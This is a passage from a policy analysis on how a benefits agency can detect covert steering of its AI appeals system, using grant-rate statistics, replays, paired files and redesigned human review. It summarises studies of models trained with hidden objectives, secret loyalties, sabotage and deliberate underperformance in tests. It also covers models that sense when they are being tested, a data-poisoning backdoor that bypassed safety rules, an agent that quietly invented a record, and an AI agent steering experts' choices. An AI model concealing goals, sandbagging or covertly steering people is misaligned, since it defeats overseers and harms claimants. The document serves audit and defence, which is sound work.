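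Suppose appeals are assigned at random among three systems, and someone has corrupted one of them to refuse a named claimant. Her appeal has a two-in-three chance of going to another system, in which case the attempt fails. To be sure of success, the person has to corrupt all three systems, which involves more people who might decline to help or might reveal the plan.

For more protection, all three systems could decide every appeal, with the majority prevailing. Someone would then have to corrupt two systems to be certain of an outcome. A single corrupted system would still cast the deciding vote whenever the other two disagreed. If they disagreed about 10% of appeals, A would control the result in 100 appeals a week, but it could not defeat a claimant if both of the others ruled for them.

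Random assignment also makes broad steering easier to see. If all three systems normally grant half of their appeals and A's rate drops to 40%, its rate is 10 percentage points below that of the others. The standard error, which measures how much such a gap typically varies by chance, is

√(0.25/333 + 0.25/667) ≈ 0.034

The gap of 0.10 is therefore about three standard errors within a single week. Chance produces a gap that large, in either direction, about once in 370 comparisons. An auditor who watched only the total would see grants fall from 500 to 467, which is about two standard errors and easier to dismiss as chance.

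The operator also can't blame the mix of cases, because the lottery gives all three systems the same mix apart from chance. If A's claimants do worse for weeks on end, the likely cause is A.

The auditor shouldn't accuse anyone on one week's figures. Comparing each of three systems with the others every week makes 156 comparisons a year, so an alarm set at three standard errors would go off falsely about once every two and a half years. A real drop to 40% would set it off in only about half the weeks, because chance can narrow the gap as well as widen it. Combining two weeks of figures raises the chance of catching the drop to almost 90%.

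Narrower steering takes much longer to detect. A would receive about 17 of the 50 weekly appeals about back injuries. If its success rate for those alone fell from 50% to 40%, the gap would take about 20 weeks to reach three standard errors.

### Where three systems give little protection

Three copies of the same model under different names would amount to one decider. If the vendor trained a hidden objective into the model, all three would have it, and comparing their grant rates would not reveal it. Products from separate vendors may run on the same model, and even unrelated models tend to make the same mistakes, as Ghanem and Al-Bander's nine AI judges did. The bodies should have to disclose which model they use, and the board should refuse to approve the same one twice.

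Anything else the systems share creates the same weakness. If one office writes the system prompt for all three, the line about back injuries affects every claimant and creates no difference between the systems' rates. The same is true of a shared guidance library or a shared intake program that summarises the medical reports. Each body should receive the claimant's original papers and write its own prompt from the published legal standard. Even then, a minister who privately pressured all three bodies could lower every rate together, and an auditor would have to test the decisions themselves to find that.

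A more principled objection is that three different systems will decide some similar cases differently. Two claimants with the same injury and the same evidence could get different answers because they were randomly assigned to different systems. If the systems disagreed on 10% of appeals, the result would depend on the draw for about 100 people a week. Human judges differ too, often by much more, but a government may have bought the software partly to end such differences.

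The agency can reduce these differences without removing them. Before approving a system, the board could run the same 2,000 past appeals through all three and reject any system whose results were far out of line. It should not demand perfect agreement, since systems adjusted until they always agree may come to share the same faults. The weekly comparison should account for the small differences that remain. If A's grant rate has always been 3 points lower than the others', the auditor should look for a change in that gap.

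A majority vote treats similar cases more evenly than a random draw, but it requires three decisions on each appeal. Computing would probably be the smaller part of the extra cost, because the agency would also need three contracts and three teams of engineers. The board and the audit office would have to examine three sets of prompts, libraries and updates. A small agency might end up with three poorly checked systems instead of one that its auditors understood well.

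A cheaper arrangement keeps one main system and sends a random 10% of appeals to an independent one. If the main system's rate fell from 50% to 40%, the gap between the two systems would reach three standard errors in about two and a half weeks. This arrangement detects steering that affects many cases, but it does little to stop an operator from helping or harming a particular claimant, whose appeal would still have a 90% chance of going to the main system.

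The benefits agency could use the 10% sample for ordinary appeals and have three systems vote on appeals where someone has a strong reason to interfere, such as one that would make a large employer pay. The rules would have to define those appeals in advance, perhaps by the amount at stake, because a manager who could choose them case by case would also be choosing who decides them.

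## Testing decisions for signs of steering

Many agencies will run only one system, so their auditors can't compare randomly assigned systems, but they can still test that one system's decisions. The benefits agency's audit office can monitor the grant rate, run test files through the system, or examine the model itself. Each method costs more than the one before.

### Watching the grant rate

The cheapest test needs only the weekly totals. Suppose grants fall from the usual 50% of 1,000 appeals to 45%. The standard error of a weekly rate is

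√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.5 × 0.5/1,000) ≈ 0.016

where p is the usual rate and n is the number of appeals. A fall of 0.05 is just over three standard errors. Chance alone would move the rate that far, up or down, in about one week out of 630.

Now suppose someone forces a refusal in one appeal out of every 200, or five a week. About half of those claimants would have lost anyway, so the grant rate falls by only 0.25 percentage points. An auditor who compares a period before the change with an equal period after it needs this many appeals in each period:

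n = 2p(1 − p)(1.96 + 0.84)²/d²

Here d is the change in the rate. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. With p = 0.5 and d = 0.0025, n is about 627,000 appeals, which the agency takes 12 years to decide. By the end of the second period, nearly 1,600 people would have lost benefits they should have had. For a fall of 5 points, the same formula gives 1,568 appeals, which the agency decides in less than two weeks.

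Tracking smaller groups can make narrow steering easier to see. To detect a drop in the success rate for back injuries from 50% to 40%, the auditor needs about 390 back-injury appeals in each period, or eight weeks' worth. But the auditor first has to think of checking back injuries. Watching 100 groups every week instead, with an alarm set at three standard errors, would produce about 14 false alarms a year. The audit office should therefore use the change log to decide which groups to watch after each change, and write the list down before it sees any results.

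### When the caseload changes

The grant rate can also change because the mix of people appealing has changed. Suppose claimants with a report from their own doctor win 75% of the time, and the rest win 25%.

| Week | Grants with a doctor's report | Grants without one | All grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 375 of 500 (75%) | 125 of 500 (25%) | 500 |
| Fewer reports, same treatment | 300 of 400 (75%) | 150 of 600 (25%) | 450 |
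| More reports, harsher treatment | 400 of 600 (67%) | 100 of 400 (25%) | 500 |

In the middle row, a legal charity that used to pay for reports may have closed, so grants fall by 50 even though the system treats everyone as before. In the last row, the system wrongly refuses 50 people a week, but the total doesn't change because more claimants have good evidence.

To separate the two effects, the auditor weights each group's current success rate by that group's share in a normal week. The adjusted rate is 50% for the middle row and about 46% for the last one, so only the last row sets off an alarm.

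However, this correction relies on the agency's own labels. If someone altered the intake software to overlook 100 doctors' reports a week, those claimants would count as having no report. The figures would then match the middle row exactly, and the auditor would attribute the fall to the caseload. The audit office should check the labels against the original papers for a random sample of appeals.

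Caseloads rarely change overnight, so a drop on the day of an edit to the system, like the one in ICE's releases in June 2017, is better evidence of steering than a slow decline.

Averages can hide evidence that is obvious in a single case. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the audit that Anthropic runs before it releases a model. They gave an auditor five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company's work. Auditing software generated about 2,100 test conversations and scored them, but the average scores exposed only one of the three. The software had almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, and the human auditor found the other two by reading the conversations with the worst scores. The benefits agency's auditors should likewise read some decisions every week, starting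 with refusals of claimants whose evidence looks strong.

### Replaying past appeals through a new version

In a replay, the audit office keeps a set of past appeals and runs all of them through each new version before the board approves it. The old and new versions decide the same appeals, so a change in the caseload can't cause differences between their decisions.

The auditor counts the appeals that went from a grant to a refusal (b) and those that went the other way (c), and ignores the rest. If the new version is no harsher than the old one, b and c should be about equal. A standard statistic, from McNemar's test, measures the imbalance:

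z = (b − c)/√(b + c)

Suppose that out of 2,000 appeals, 40 change to a refusal and 10 change to a grant. Then z is 30/√50, or about 4.2 standard errors. The grant rate has fallen by only 1.5 points, which would be less than one standard error if the auditor had compared two separate groups of 2,000 appeals. (The office should also run the old version twice to learn how many decisions change by chance.)

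The list of changed decisions is often more useful than the statistic. About 100 of the 2,000 appeals would concern back injuries, and the new line in the prompt would turn about ten of those into refusals and change almost none of the other decisions. An auditor could read all ten in an afternoon and notice what they have in common.

Lawful changes also alter decisions, but the auditor can predict which ones. If the board has approved raising the threshold from 60 to 65, only appeals that scored from 60 to 64 should have a different outcome. Any other changed decision needs an explanation.

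The size of the set depends on how rare the steering is. If it touches a share q of the kinds of file in the set, the chance that n randomly chosen files include at least one is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 1%, a set of about 300 files has a 95% chance of including at least one that the steering applies to, but that file's result may not change. The line about back injuries applies to 5% of appeals and changes the outcome of only a tenth of those, or 0.5% of all appeals. The office would need about 600 files for a 95% chance of seeing at least one changed decision.

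A replay compares each version of the system with the one before, so a system that someone steered from its first day would pass every time. To detect such steering, tribunal judges could decide a few hundred of the files afresh, without seeing the system's answers.

### Files that differ only in a name

A replay also can't reveal favouritism toward a party unless that party's name appears in the files. To test for it, the auditor makes two copies of an appeal that differ only in the party's name or affiliation. One copy of the warehouse worker's appeal could name a large employer that would have to pay if she won, and the other could name an invented company of the same size.

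Suppose the auditor makes 100 such pairs and the two copies get different decisions in 14 of them. In 12 of the 14, the claimant loses when the file names the real employer. If the name made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 77 tries. But an auditor who tested 50 employers would have almost an even chance of finding at least one such result by luck. The auditor should repeat the test with 100 new pairs before accusing anyone.

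Comparing scores catches smaller effects than comparing decisions. If a claimant's score typically varies by 3 points from one run to the next, the average difference across 100 pairs has a standard error of about 0.4 points. A name that lowers scores by 2 points would be easy to detect, even if it rarely changed a decision.

Knowing which name to vary is much harder. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with planted behaviours and had an AI program audit them. Some of the models gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditing program rarely discovered this through ordinary conversation. With a tool that made the model write messages its users might send, the program found the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one such model and 14 of 16 on another. The tool helped because some of those messages mentioned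 Anthropic, and the program then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies.

Changing the name in a file may not reveal favouritism unless the rest of the file matches the circumstances that trigger it. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained small models to favour one politician in certain circumstances. Auditors who knew both the politician and the circumstances repeated their tests with four other politicians' names. The favouritism appeared in 18% of attempts with the favoured politician's name and in 4 to 8% with the others. In a different test, auditors who knew only the politician saw no clear difference between the names.

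The audit office can begin with parties that have an obvious stake, such as the largest employers, the legal charities that most often sue the agency, and the vendor's owners and competitors. It should put each party's name into several kinds of appeal, including ones where that party could lose money.

### Who should hold the files

Only the audit office should hold the set of test files. The board needs the results but not the files, and neither the agency nor the vendor should see the files. Even honest engineers who had them might adjust the next version until it did well on them, and good results would then mean little. The office can keep the files secret by running them on its own copy of the system. It should keep most of the set fixed, so that it can compare versions over several years, and replace perhaps a quarter each year as the law and the caseload change. Past appeals contain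 medical details, so the office also has to replace the claimants' names and addresses.

The files must look like live appeals, because a model may respond differently to something that looks like a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that translates a model's internal numbers into words. Using it, Anthropic found signs that its Claude models were registering a test in 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations. In the technical paper, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to make them more realistic, and the signs became less common or stayed about the same. Several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

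None of these tests involved benefits appeals, but the remedy takes little effort. The audit office should start from real appeals, keep their scanning errors and missing pages, and change only the details the test requires. When it tests the live system, it should spread the files over several weeks, since 300 neat appeals arriving on the same day would look odd.

### Biases, backdoors and secret loyalties

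Someone with access to a model's training can plant a hidden objective in the model. Examining the model for such an objective is the most expensive test. *AI Integrity*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), distinguishes three ways to corrupt a model so that it serves an attacker. This table applies them to the benefits agency.

| Kind | How it might appear in appeals | What is most likely to reveal it |
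|---|---|---|
| Systematic bias | The model undervalues evidence about back injuries in every appeal | Grant rates by diagnosis, and files that judges have decided afresh |
| Backdoor | The model refuses any appeal that contains a certain phrase | The training data, or a test file that happens to contain the phrase |
| Secret loyalty | The model favours one employer whenever its money is at stake, with whatever reasoning suits the case | Paired files with the right name, the training data, or the model's internal numbers |

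IAPS considers bias the least worrying of these because standard tests can find it fairly easily. That ranking makes sense for national security, which is IAPS's main concern. It suits a benefits agency less well, because 260 people a year could lose their benefits to a bias against back injuries, and no standard test covers that bias.

Backdoors already exist outside laboratories. IAPS reports that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code collections that DeepSeek used for training, and that the text gave users a way past its model's safety rules. IAPS thought models were not yet capable of the most sophisticated secret loyalties, in which a model pursues its sponsor's interests across many situations without a trigger.

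The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. In covert steering, however, the operator may have ordered the training that created the loyalty. According to Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, some loyalties respond only to a narrow trigger and others to the model's reading of the whole situation, and some lead to one fixed action while others leave the model to choose. A model whose loyalty is broad in both respects can judge when and how to serve the actor, as a corrupt official would.

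IAPS recommends four defences: securing the computers used to build and run the model, auditing the training data, auditing the model, and blocking harmful behaviour while it runs. It says that all four are badly underdeveloped and that the market won't fix this alone.

### Anthropic's 2025 exercise

The best evidence on whether auditors can find a hidden objective comes from exercises in which researchers plant one and ask others to look for it. Anthropic ran such an exercise in 2025 with a version of its Claude Haiku 3.5 model. AI companies often train models with a second program that scores their answers, and the researchers trained this model on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 faults in such programs. They then taught it to exploit 47 of these faults and conceal this. The resulting behaviors, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, looked random, and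 auditors had to find their common cause to win.

Three of the four human teams succeeded. The Foundation for American Innovation cited this exercise in arguing that an evaluator needs extensive access. Researchers have since given the same task to AI auditors in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) and in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' study.

| Auditor | Access | Result |
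|---|---|---|
| Three human teams, 2025 | Internal numbers and training data | All three found the goal |
| Fourth human team, 2025 | Without that access | Did not find it |
| AI auditor, July 2025 | Internal numbers and training data | Found it in 13% of attempts, or 42% when many auditors pooled their findings |
| AI auditor, May 2026 | Internal numbers, older tools | Found it in less than 3% of attempts |
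| AI auditor, May 2026 | Internal numbers, plus the tool that translates them into words | Found it in 12 to 15% of attempts |

The 2025 and 2026 AI auditors used different models and software, so their percentages are not directly comparable. The last two rows can be compared with each other, and they suggest that auditors can now sometimes find a hidden goal by examining the model itself. This matters for an agency whose vendor refuses to hand over its training data, although a success rate of 15% is far too low for a clean report to be much evidence that a model has no hidden goal.

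Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that auditors who could search only the earliest training data, which contained the invented documents, did better than auditors who could search everything. Given all the data, the AI auditor mostly searched the later stages, where it seemed to expect the problem. An audit office with a small budget should divide the data among several people so that somebody reads each part.

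### Newer models and tools

Later exercises confirm that what auditors know and can access matters more than how they question a model. Lamerton and Roger had auditors examine models that favoured a particular politician. When the auditors had no information about which politician it was, all five methods of questioning failed in every attempt. Auditors who knew the name succeeded in at most 17% of attempts with any one method. Reading the training data worked much better. An AI monitor picked out planted conversations even when they made up only about 3% of the total, though more of its picks were wrong when the share was lower.

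Sheshadri and colleagues compared tools across their 56 models, counting an audit as successful if one of the auditor's ten guesses was right. The AI auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58% with the best tool, which had the model continue many different pieces of text. Tools that read the model's internal numbers helped with some models but did worse overall than the best questioning tools. The average success rate on the hardest models to audit was 22%, and nine of the twelve tools did worse than no tool.

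Some of these failures came from false leads. One tool altered the model's internal numbers to make its answers more honest, but the altered models often gave answers that falsely described faults in themselves. Auditors who used this tool succeeded only 22% of the time.

Britain's AI Security Institute had similar trouble with models that deliberately underperform in tests. It tried ten detection methods, with mixed success. According to *Auditing games for sandbagging*, the auditors classified one model in five correctly, and two in five once they could train the models further. Treutlein and colleagues had far better results. Their auditor classified all five models correctly within two hours, but the three saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their goal and sometimes wrote about it openly.

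*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that audits before release have quickly come to use the tool that translates internal numbers into words. The tool uses two copies of the model. One turns the internal numbers at some point in a text into a short description, and the other tries to rebuild the numbers from that description alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain what the numbers encode.

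Two of Bazzani and Mossing's tests, which used a small public model, resemble benefits work. In one, the model was given clerical tasks with a broken tool and sometimes invented a record without disclosing it. The descriptions included phrases such as "mock license records". In the other, the model identified a writer's native language more accurately from the descriptions than from the writer's own text. An auditor could use the same method to check whether an appeals model detects a claimant's native language, which its decision letters would never mention.

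Registering a trait doesn't prove that the model uses it, though. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, improving the tool didn't make its descriptions better at showing that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. They cite other research in which such tools were no better than reading the conversation at predicting whether an edited prompt would change a model's behaviour. Comparing paired files tests this directly, so it works best to use the descriptions to help choose which trait to vary and the pairs to check whether it matters.

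The descriptions also contain false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right even when the details are invented, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring points in the text. Bazzani and Mossing made the descriptions substantially more accurate by briefly rewarding true statements at the end of training, but some errors remained.

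### How much evidence justifies suspending a version

Most alarms will be false if steering is rare. Suppose one new version in 100 is steered, and a test catches 80% of steered versions but also flags 5% of unsteered ones. Out of 10,000 versions, it would flag 80 steered ones and 495 unsteered ones, so only 14% of the flagged versions would be steered. If a second test with the same error rates, run on fresh files, also flagged a version, the probability that it was steered would rise to 72%.

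Whether 72% is enough depends on what the agency would do instead. Let L be the weekly harm from leaving a steered version running, and C the weekly harm from suspending an honest one. Suspension does less harm on average when the probability of steering is above

C/(C + L)

Suppose the steering would cause five people a week to lose their benefits, as the line about back injuries does. If the agency can restore the previous version, a false alarm does harm mainly by bringing back whatever faults the new version had fixed. If those faults wrongly cause one person a week to lose their benefits, the agency should switch back whenever the probability of steering is above 1/6, or about 17%.

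If the agency has no earlier version to restore, it has to send the appeals to human officers. They might decide only 600 of the 1,000, leaving 400 people to wait. If 20 such delays are as bad as one lost benefit, C is 20 and the agency should stop the system only above 80%. Two alarms would justify restoring the old version but not stopping the system, and a single alarm would justify neither. All these numbers are invented, but an agency should choose its own before the first alarm, because officials who set the threshold afterwards can choose whichever one suits them.

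In Treutlein and colleagues' exercise, the auditor put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the three sabotaging models and wanted to block their wide release. For the two harmless models, the auditor's estimate was below 50%, though there were some warning signs to follow up. An agency can't count on seeing such a wide gap between sabotaging and harmless models.

The response should depend as much on the kind of evidence as on the number of alarms. An unapproved sentence in the running prompt, or training data that teaches the model to favour an employer, justifies immediate suspension without any statistics. A paired-file result that holds up on new files should be enough to justify restoring the previous version while the audit office looks for the cause. A fall in the grant rate should lead to a replay the same week. A statement from a tool that reads the model's internal numbers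 is only a lead, because such tools sometimes produce false statements. An AI auditor's list of ten guesses is also only a lead, since at least nine may be wrong.

Auditors also need an untouched model for comparison. When Lamerton and Roger's auditors knew exactly what to look for, their leading questions produced apparently loyal answers from one small model in 70% of audits, although nobody had trained it to be loyal. The version trained to be loyal gave such answers in 40% of audits.

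Restoring the previous version may not help if the vendor planted the objective, because it may contain the same model. The agency would then need to use a release from before the suspect training, use another vendor's model, or have its officers decide the appeals. Whichever it chooses, it should decide again every appeal it refused under the suspended version, starting with the kind of case that triggered the alarm.

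## What human reviewers and appeals can catch

An officer signs every decision at the benefits agency, a safeguard that operators often cite when defending AI decision systems. But the officer would have to notice the steering from the drafts alone. Because of the line about back injuries, five people a week lose their benefits. Ten officers share the work, so each sees about five back-injury appeals a week and one extra refusal every two weeks. The draft for that refusal gives a plausible reason, perhaps that the claimant's doctor saw her only twice. Even an attentive officer would have little evidence of steering, and a recent experiment suggests that many would adopt the reason as their own.

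### The judgment-call trial

People usually assume that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter, as Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) puts it. To test this, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, gave 50 professional analysts data from an invented farming cooperative. The analysts had to recommend whether to extend an advisory service to every farm or close it. They worked for about an hour with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs the code for an analysis. The cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3 to 4% but had not defined productivity, so each analyst had four choices to make:

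- whether to measure the harvest per hectare or per unit of operating cost
- whether to compare how farms changed over time, or compare their results directly with statistical adjustments
- whether to estimate the effect on farms that had joined the service or on all members
- whether to count every farm equally or give large producers more weight

Both options were defensible each time, and each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points. For each analyst, a separate coin flip determined which option the agent would favour at each choice, and a fifth flip determined which final recommendation it would favour. A hidden system prompt told the agent to make the best honest case for its option, without falsifying data, and allowed it to change sides if the data clearly supported the other option. The analysts did not know about the coin flips.

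On the four analytical choices, analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option if their agent favoured it than if their agent favoured the alternative. Agreement ranged from 81% on which farms to cover to 92% on how to measure productivity, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese press report with a lurid headline and many of the paper's figures.

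KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that in 77% of the decisions, the agent put forward its option before the analyst had stated a preference. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. In 38 cases, the analyst stated a preference first. Of these analysts, 60% switched when the agent favoured the other option, compared with 6% when it agreed with them. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the material and writing a plan. The agent recommended changing two choices in the plan, and the analyst typed "Okay, let use you recomendation".

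The agent had less direct effect on the final recommendation. When it favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended extending it, compared with 36% when it favoured closing it. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimated the effect at 17 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.069. If the agent's final advice had made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur about 7% of the time, so the result is not statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold.

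That is less reassuring than it sounds, because the analysts already had their estimates by then, and those estimates depended on the earlier choices. In an unplanned analysis, the coin flips for the four choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or close, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. Someone steering the benefits agency could likewise change how much a doctor's report counts without altering the words "grant" and "refuse".

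The analysts' own accounts left out most of this influence. When asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. About half (52%) rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Those who had followed the agent on all four choices were about as confident as the rest (71 out of 100, against 73), and nobody suspected that its preferences had been set in advance. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI reveals only part of its influence. An agency that surveys its officers about the drafts would also miss some of that influence.

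### How far the trial applies to an appeals office

The trial was limited to one invented task with made-up data, and the analysts knew the methods but not the subject. Nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after 17 people had started, which weakens the usual protection against choosing a convenient analysis. But an effect of 72 points is far too large to be explained by the choice of analysis.

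In *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, Lasser (2026) calls the task low-stakes and fairly value-neutral, and suspects that people are harder to influence on matters they care about. That is plausible but untested here. An officer with strong views on benefit fraud might resist a generous draft but readily accept a strict one.

Both options were defensible, so an analyst who followed the agent made no mistake, and the trial can't show that experts would accept a wrong answer. This limitation matters less for covert steering than it seems, because a careful operator would steer exactly the questions on which either answer looks reasonable. KIberblick points out that a review looking only for errors will miss such a choice.

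Hiring more experienced officers may not help much. Research experience, education and trust in AI did not reliably change the effect, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), although the study's 50 participants were too few to rule out modest differences. The Transmitter describes an older experiment with a similar result, in which researchers changed the asking prices on property listings. The false prices influenced experienced estate agents' valuations as much as undergraduates', but the students admitted it and the agents largely denied it.

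Removing the AI has drawbacks too. Eleven other analysts chose to work without the agent, and six of them made serious errors, compared with three of the 50 who used it. Their median time was 90 minutes, against 65 for the agent's users. The comparison is weak because the analysts chose their own group, but it gives an agency a reason to redesign its review before giving up the software.

### Reviewers who resist

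By contrast, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed studies of software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend or miss court, and concluded that the evidence does not suggest judges over-rely on it. In the first randomised field trial, which covered 1,891 cases, judges who saw the software's recommendation followed it 70% of the time. Their error rates in predicting who would reoffend did not differ significantly from those of judges who did not see it. Another study found that the influence of such recommendations declined over time.

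The two findings are compatible. Much of this software gives judges a risk score, whereas Claude Code supplied ready-made arguments while the analysts were still forming a view. Judges also learn things about a defendant that the software doesn't record, and they may feel freer to disagree than ICE's officers did. The benefits agency's officers read a reasoned draft and answer to a manager, so they are more like the analysts and the ICE officers than the judges.

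The experiment closest to benefits work was on default judgments, which courts give to a creditor when the debtor never responds. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, trained 66 law students to check debt cases against seven legal requirements. Half the reviews came with AI recommendations that linked each answer to highlighted passages in the case file. With the AI, students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on average across the requirements and about a quarter faster. They caught most of the AI's mistakes but accepted some on questions that unassisted students got right.

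Those students were mostly checking facts they could look up on the page, such as whether a sworn statement supported the date of the last payment, and the AI's mistakes were accidental. A steered system could quote one medical report accurately and leave out a second that supports the claimant, and no highlighted passage would reveal the omission. So while the study is good evidence that officers can catch a wrong date, it is poor evidence that they would catch an instruction to give doctors' reports limited weight.

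Resisting an AI's recommendations isn't always useful, either. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which an AI tool outperformed two-thirds of radiologists, yet giving radiologists its predictions did not improve their performance on average. They often overrode the tool when it was confident. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review a study of 62 judges, some of whom improved on the software's recommendations by overriding them. Others did worse, partly because they jailed more people with out-of-state addresses, which are a weak predictor of the risk. An officer who distrusts every draft will reject some steered ones, along with many sound ones.

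### Designing a review that can detect steering

The officer could read the claimant's papers and record a decision before seeing the draft. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents ask for the user's view first, but did not test this. Their 38 cases offer only limited support for the idea, since most analysts who had stated a view abandoned it when the agent disagreed. The agency should therefore lock the first decision in its log and require officers to give a reason for changing it. Even if officers adopt the draft's decision every time, the audit office can compare their first decisions with the drafts and see that back-injury claimants do worse in the drafts.

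If an officer needs 40 minutes to decide an appeal unaided, this procedure would require about 17 officers instead of ten to handle 1,000 appeals a week, not counting the time spent reading drafts. The agency might reserve it for appeals with a lot at stake.

It takes less staff time to have people decide a new random sample of 50 appeals each week without AI. This takes about 33 hours, less than one officer's working week. These reviewers should work for the tribunal or the audit office, because officers who have signed the system's drafts for years may have absorbed its standards.

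Worledge and colleagues provide evidence that a second review finds errors that routine review misses. Their research assistants re-examined 188 debt cases in which a Los Angeles court had given judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, and another 10% should have led to a smaller award. Court staff had averaged about four minutes a case, while the assistants took 14, and three of them checked each case. However, the study did not involve steering.

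The size of the sample limits what it can detect. Suppose people and an honest system disagree on 20% of appeals, equally often in each direction. Someone then makes the system refuse a further 5% of appeals, all of which people would grant. After 18 weeks the sample would contain 900 appeals, including about 135 that only the people granted and 90 that only the system granted. By McNemar's test, that imbalance is

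z = (135 − 90)/√(135 + 90) = 3

Watching the grant rate would reveal such a fall much sooner, but the fresh sample also works if someone steered the system from its first day.

With the same background rate of disagreement, the audit office would need about 270 back-injury appeals to see the effect of the line about back injuries this clearly. A random sample contains two or three a week, so collecting them would take two years. If the office used the change log to pick out back injuries and drew 25 of those appeals a week, it would take 11 weeks.

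In the trial, the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents present the best case for each option. This is a sensible defence against a model's unplanned preferences, which can be strong. When the agent was not assigned a side, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. The defence is weak against a dishonest operator, who would also write the instructions for the opposing case. The agency could instead get that case from another vendor's model or from the claimant's representative.

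Officers should see which version of the system produced each draft, along with a list of that version's recent changes in plain words, such as "new wording on reports from the claimant's own doctor", because a version code alone would mean nothing to them. An officer who has noticed harsher drafts could then connect them to a listed change and alert the audit office. None of these experiments tested whether such a notice helps, so the case for it rests on common sense and the very little effort it would take.

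**Published override rates.** The total rate at which officers reject drafts can mislead, as it did at ICE. The agency should publish separate rates for grants and refusals, by version and type of case, next to the results of the fresh sample. If officers override 2% of back-injury refusals while the fresh deciders would reverse 20%, the officers' review provides little protection. Publishing each officer's rate by name could frighten officers into agreeing with the drafts, so only the audit office should see individual rates. There is no experimental evidence here that publishing override rates makes review more independent.

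### What an appeal can reveal

A refused claimant can take her case to the tribunal. Suppose that 10% do so, that the tribunal normally reverses 20% of the refusals it sees, and that it reverses every refusal caused by the line about back injuries. The figures for a year of back-injury cases would be:

| | Honest version | Steered version |
|---|---|---|
| Refused by the agency | 1,300 | 1,560 |
| Taken to the tribunal | 130 | 156 |
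| Reversed by the tribunal | 26 | 52 |
| Share of tribunal cases reversed | 20% | 33% |

The tribunal restores benefits to 26 of the 260 people whom the steering harmed. The other 234 never appeal, so the tribunal's figures don't include them. The 26 successful appeals don't help them either, because each one corrects a single decision and leaves the steering sentence in the prompt.

Someone who counted back-injury cases separately would see the reversal rate rise by three standard errors in about six months. Across all the agency's cases at the tribunal, the rate would rise only from 20% to about 21%. The tribunal should therefore send every reversal to the audit office with its version identifier and subject, so that a cluster of reversals leads to a replay of past appeals.

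If the tribunal used the same system, it would probably uphold the 26 steered refusals as well. It would reverse 26 of 156 cases, or 17%, and the agency's decisions would appear to have improved. The judges need the original papers, and they should use either no AI or a separately controlled system from another vendor. They should also read the claimant's evidence before the agency's letter, since the letter contains the steered system's arguments.

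Assuming that harmed claimants appeal as often as others overstates how many errors the tribunal would catch, because some will believe a well-written refusal and others will be too ill to go on. The Los Angeles debt cases show that a court can miss errors when people don't contest a claim. Only 6% of defendants in such cases respond. Worledge and colleagues sampled 92 cases in which a creditor had asked for default judgment. The court granted all 92 requests, although six had defects that should have stopped it. A debtor who ignores a lawsuit differs from a claimant who gives up after a refusal, and the study did not compare contested cases. But it shows that a low rate of complaints is not evidence that decisions are sound.

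### Reopening every case that a steered version decided

If the audit office finds the line about back injuries after 26 weeks, about 130 people will have wrongly lost their benefits. Inviting them to apply for a new decision would help 13 of them if, again, only 10% did so. The agency should instead have to reopen the cases itself, in five steps:

1. The audit office or the tribunal president declares the version steered. The agency can't have this power, because it would have to pay for using it.
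2. The agency uses the version identifiers to list every decision the version made, about 26,000 in all, and writes to everyone affected. The ordinary time limits for appeals start again.
3. The audit office runs all 26,000 cases, from the original papers, through a version without the steering.
4. Officers who did not sign the first decision decide afresh every refusal that changed in the replay, plus every refusal in the group that the steering targeted.
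5. The agency pays successful claimants from the date of the first decision.

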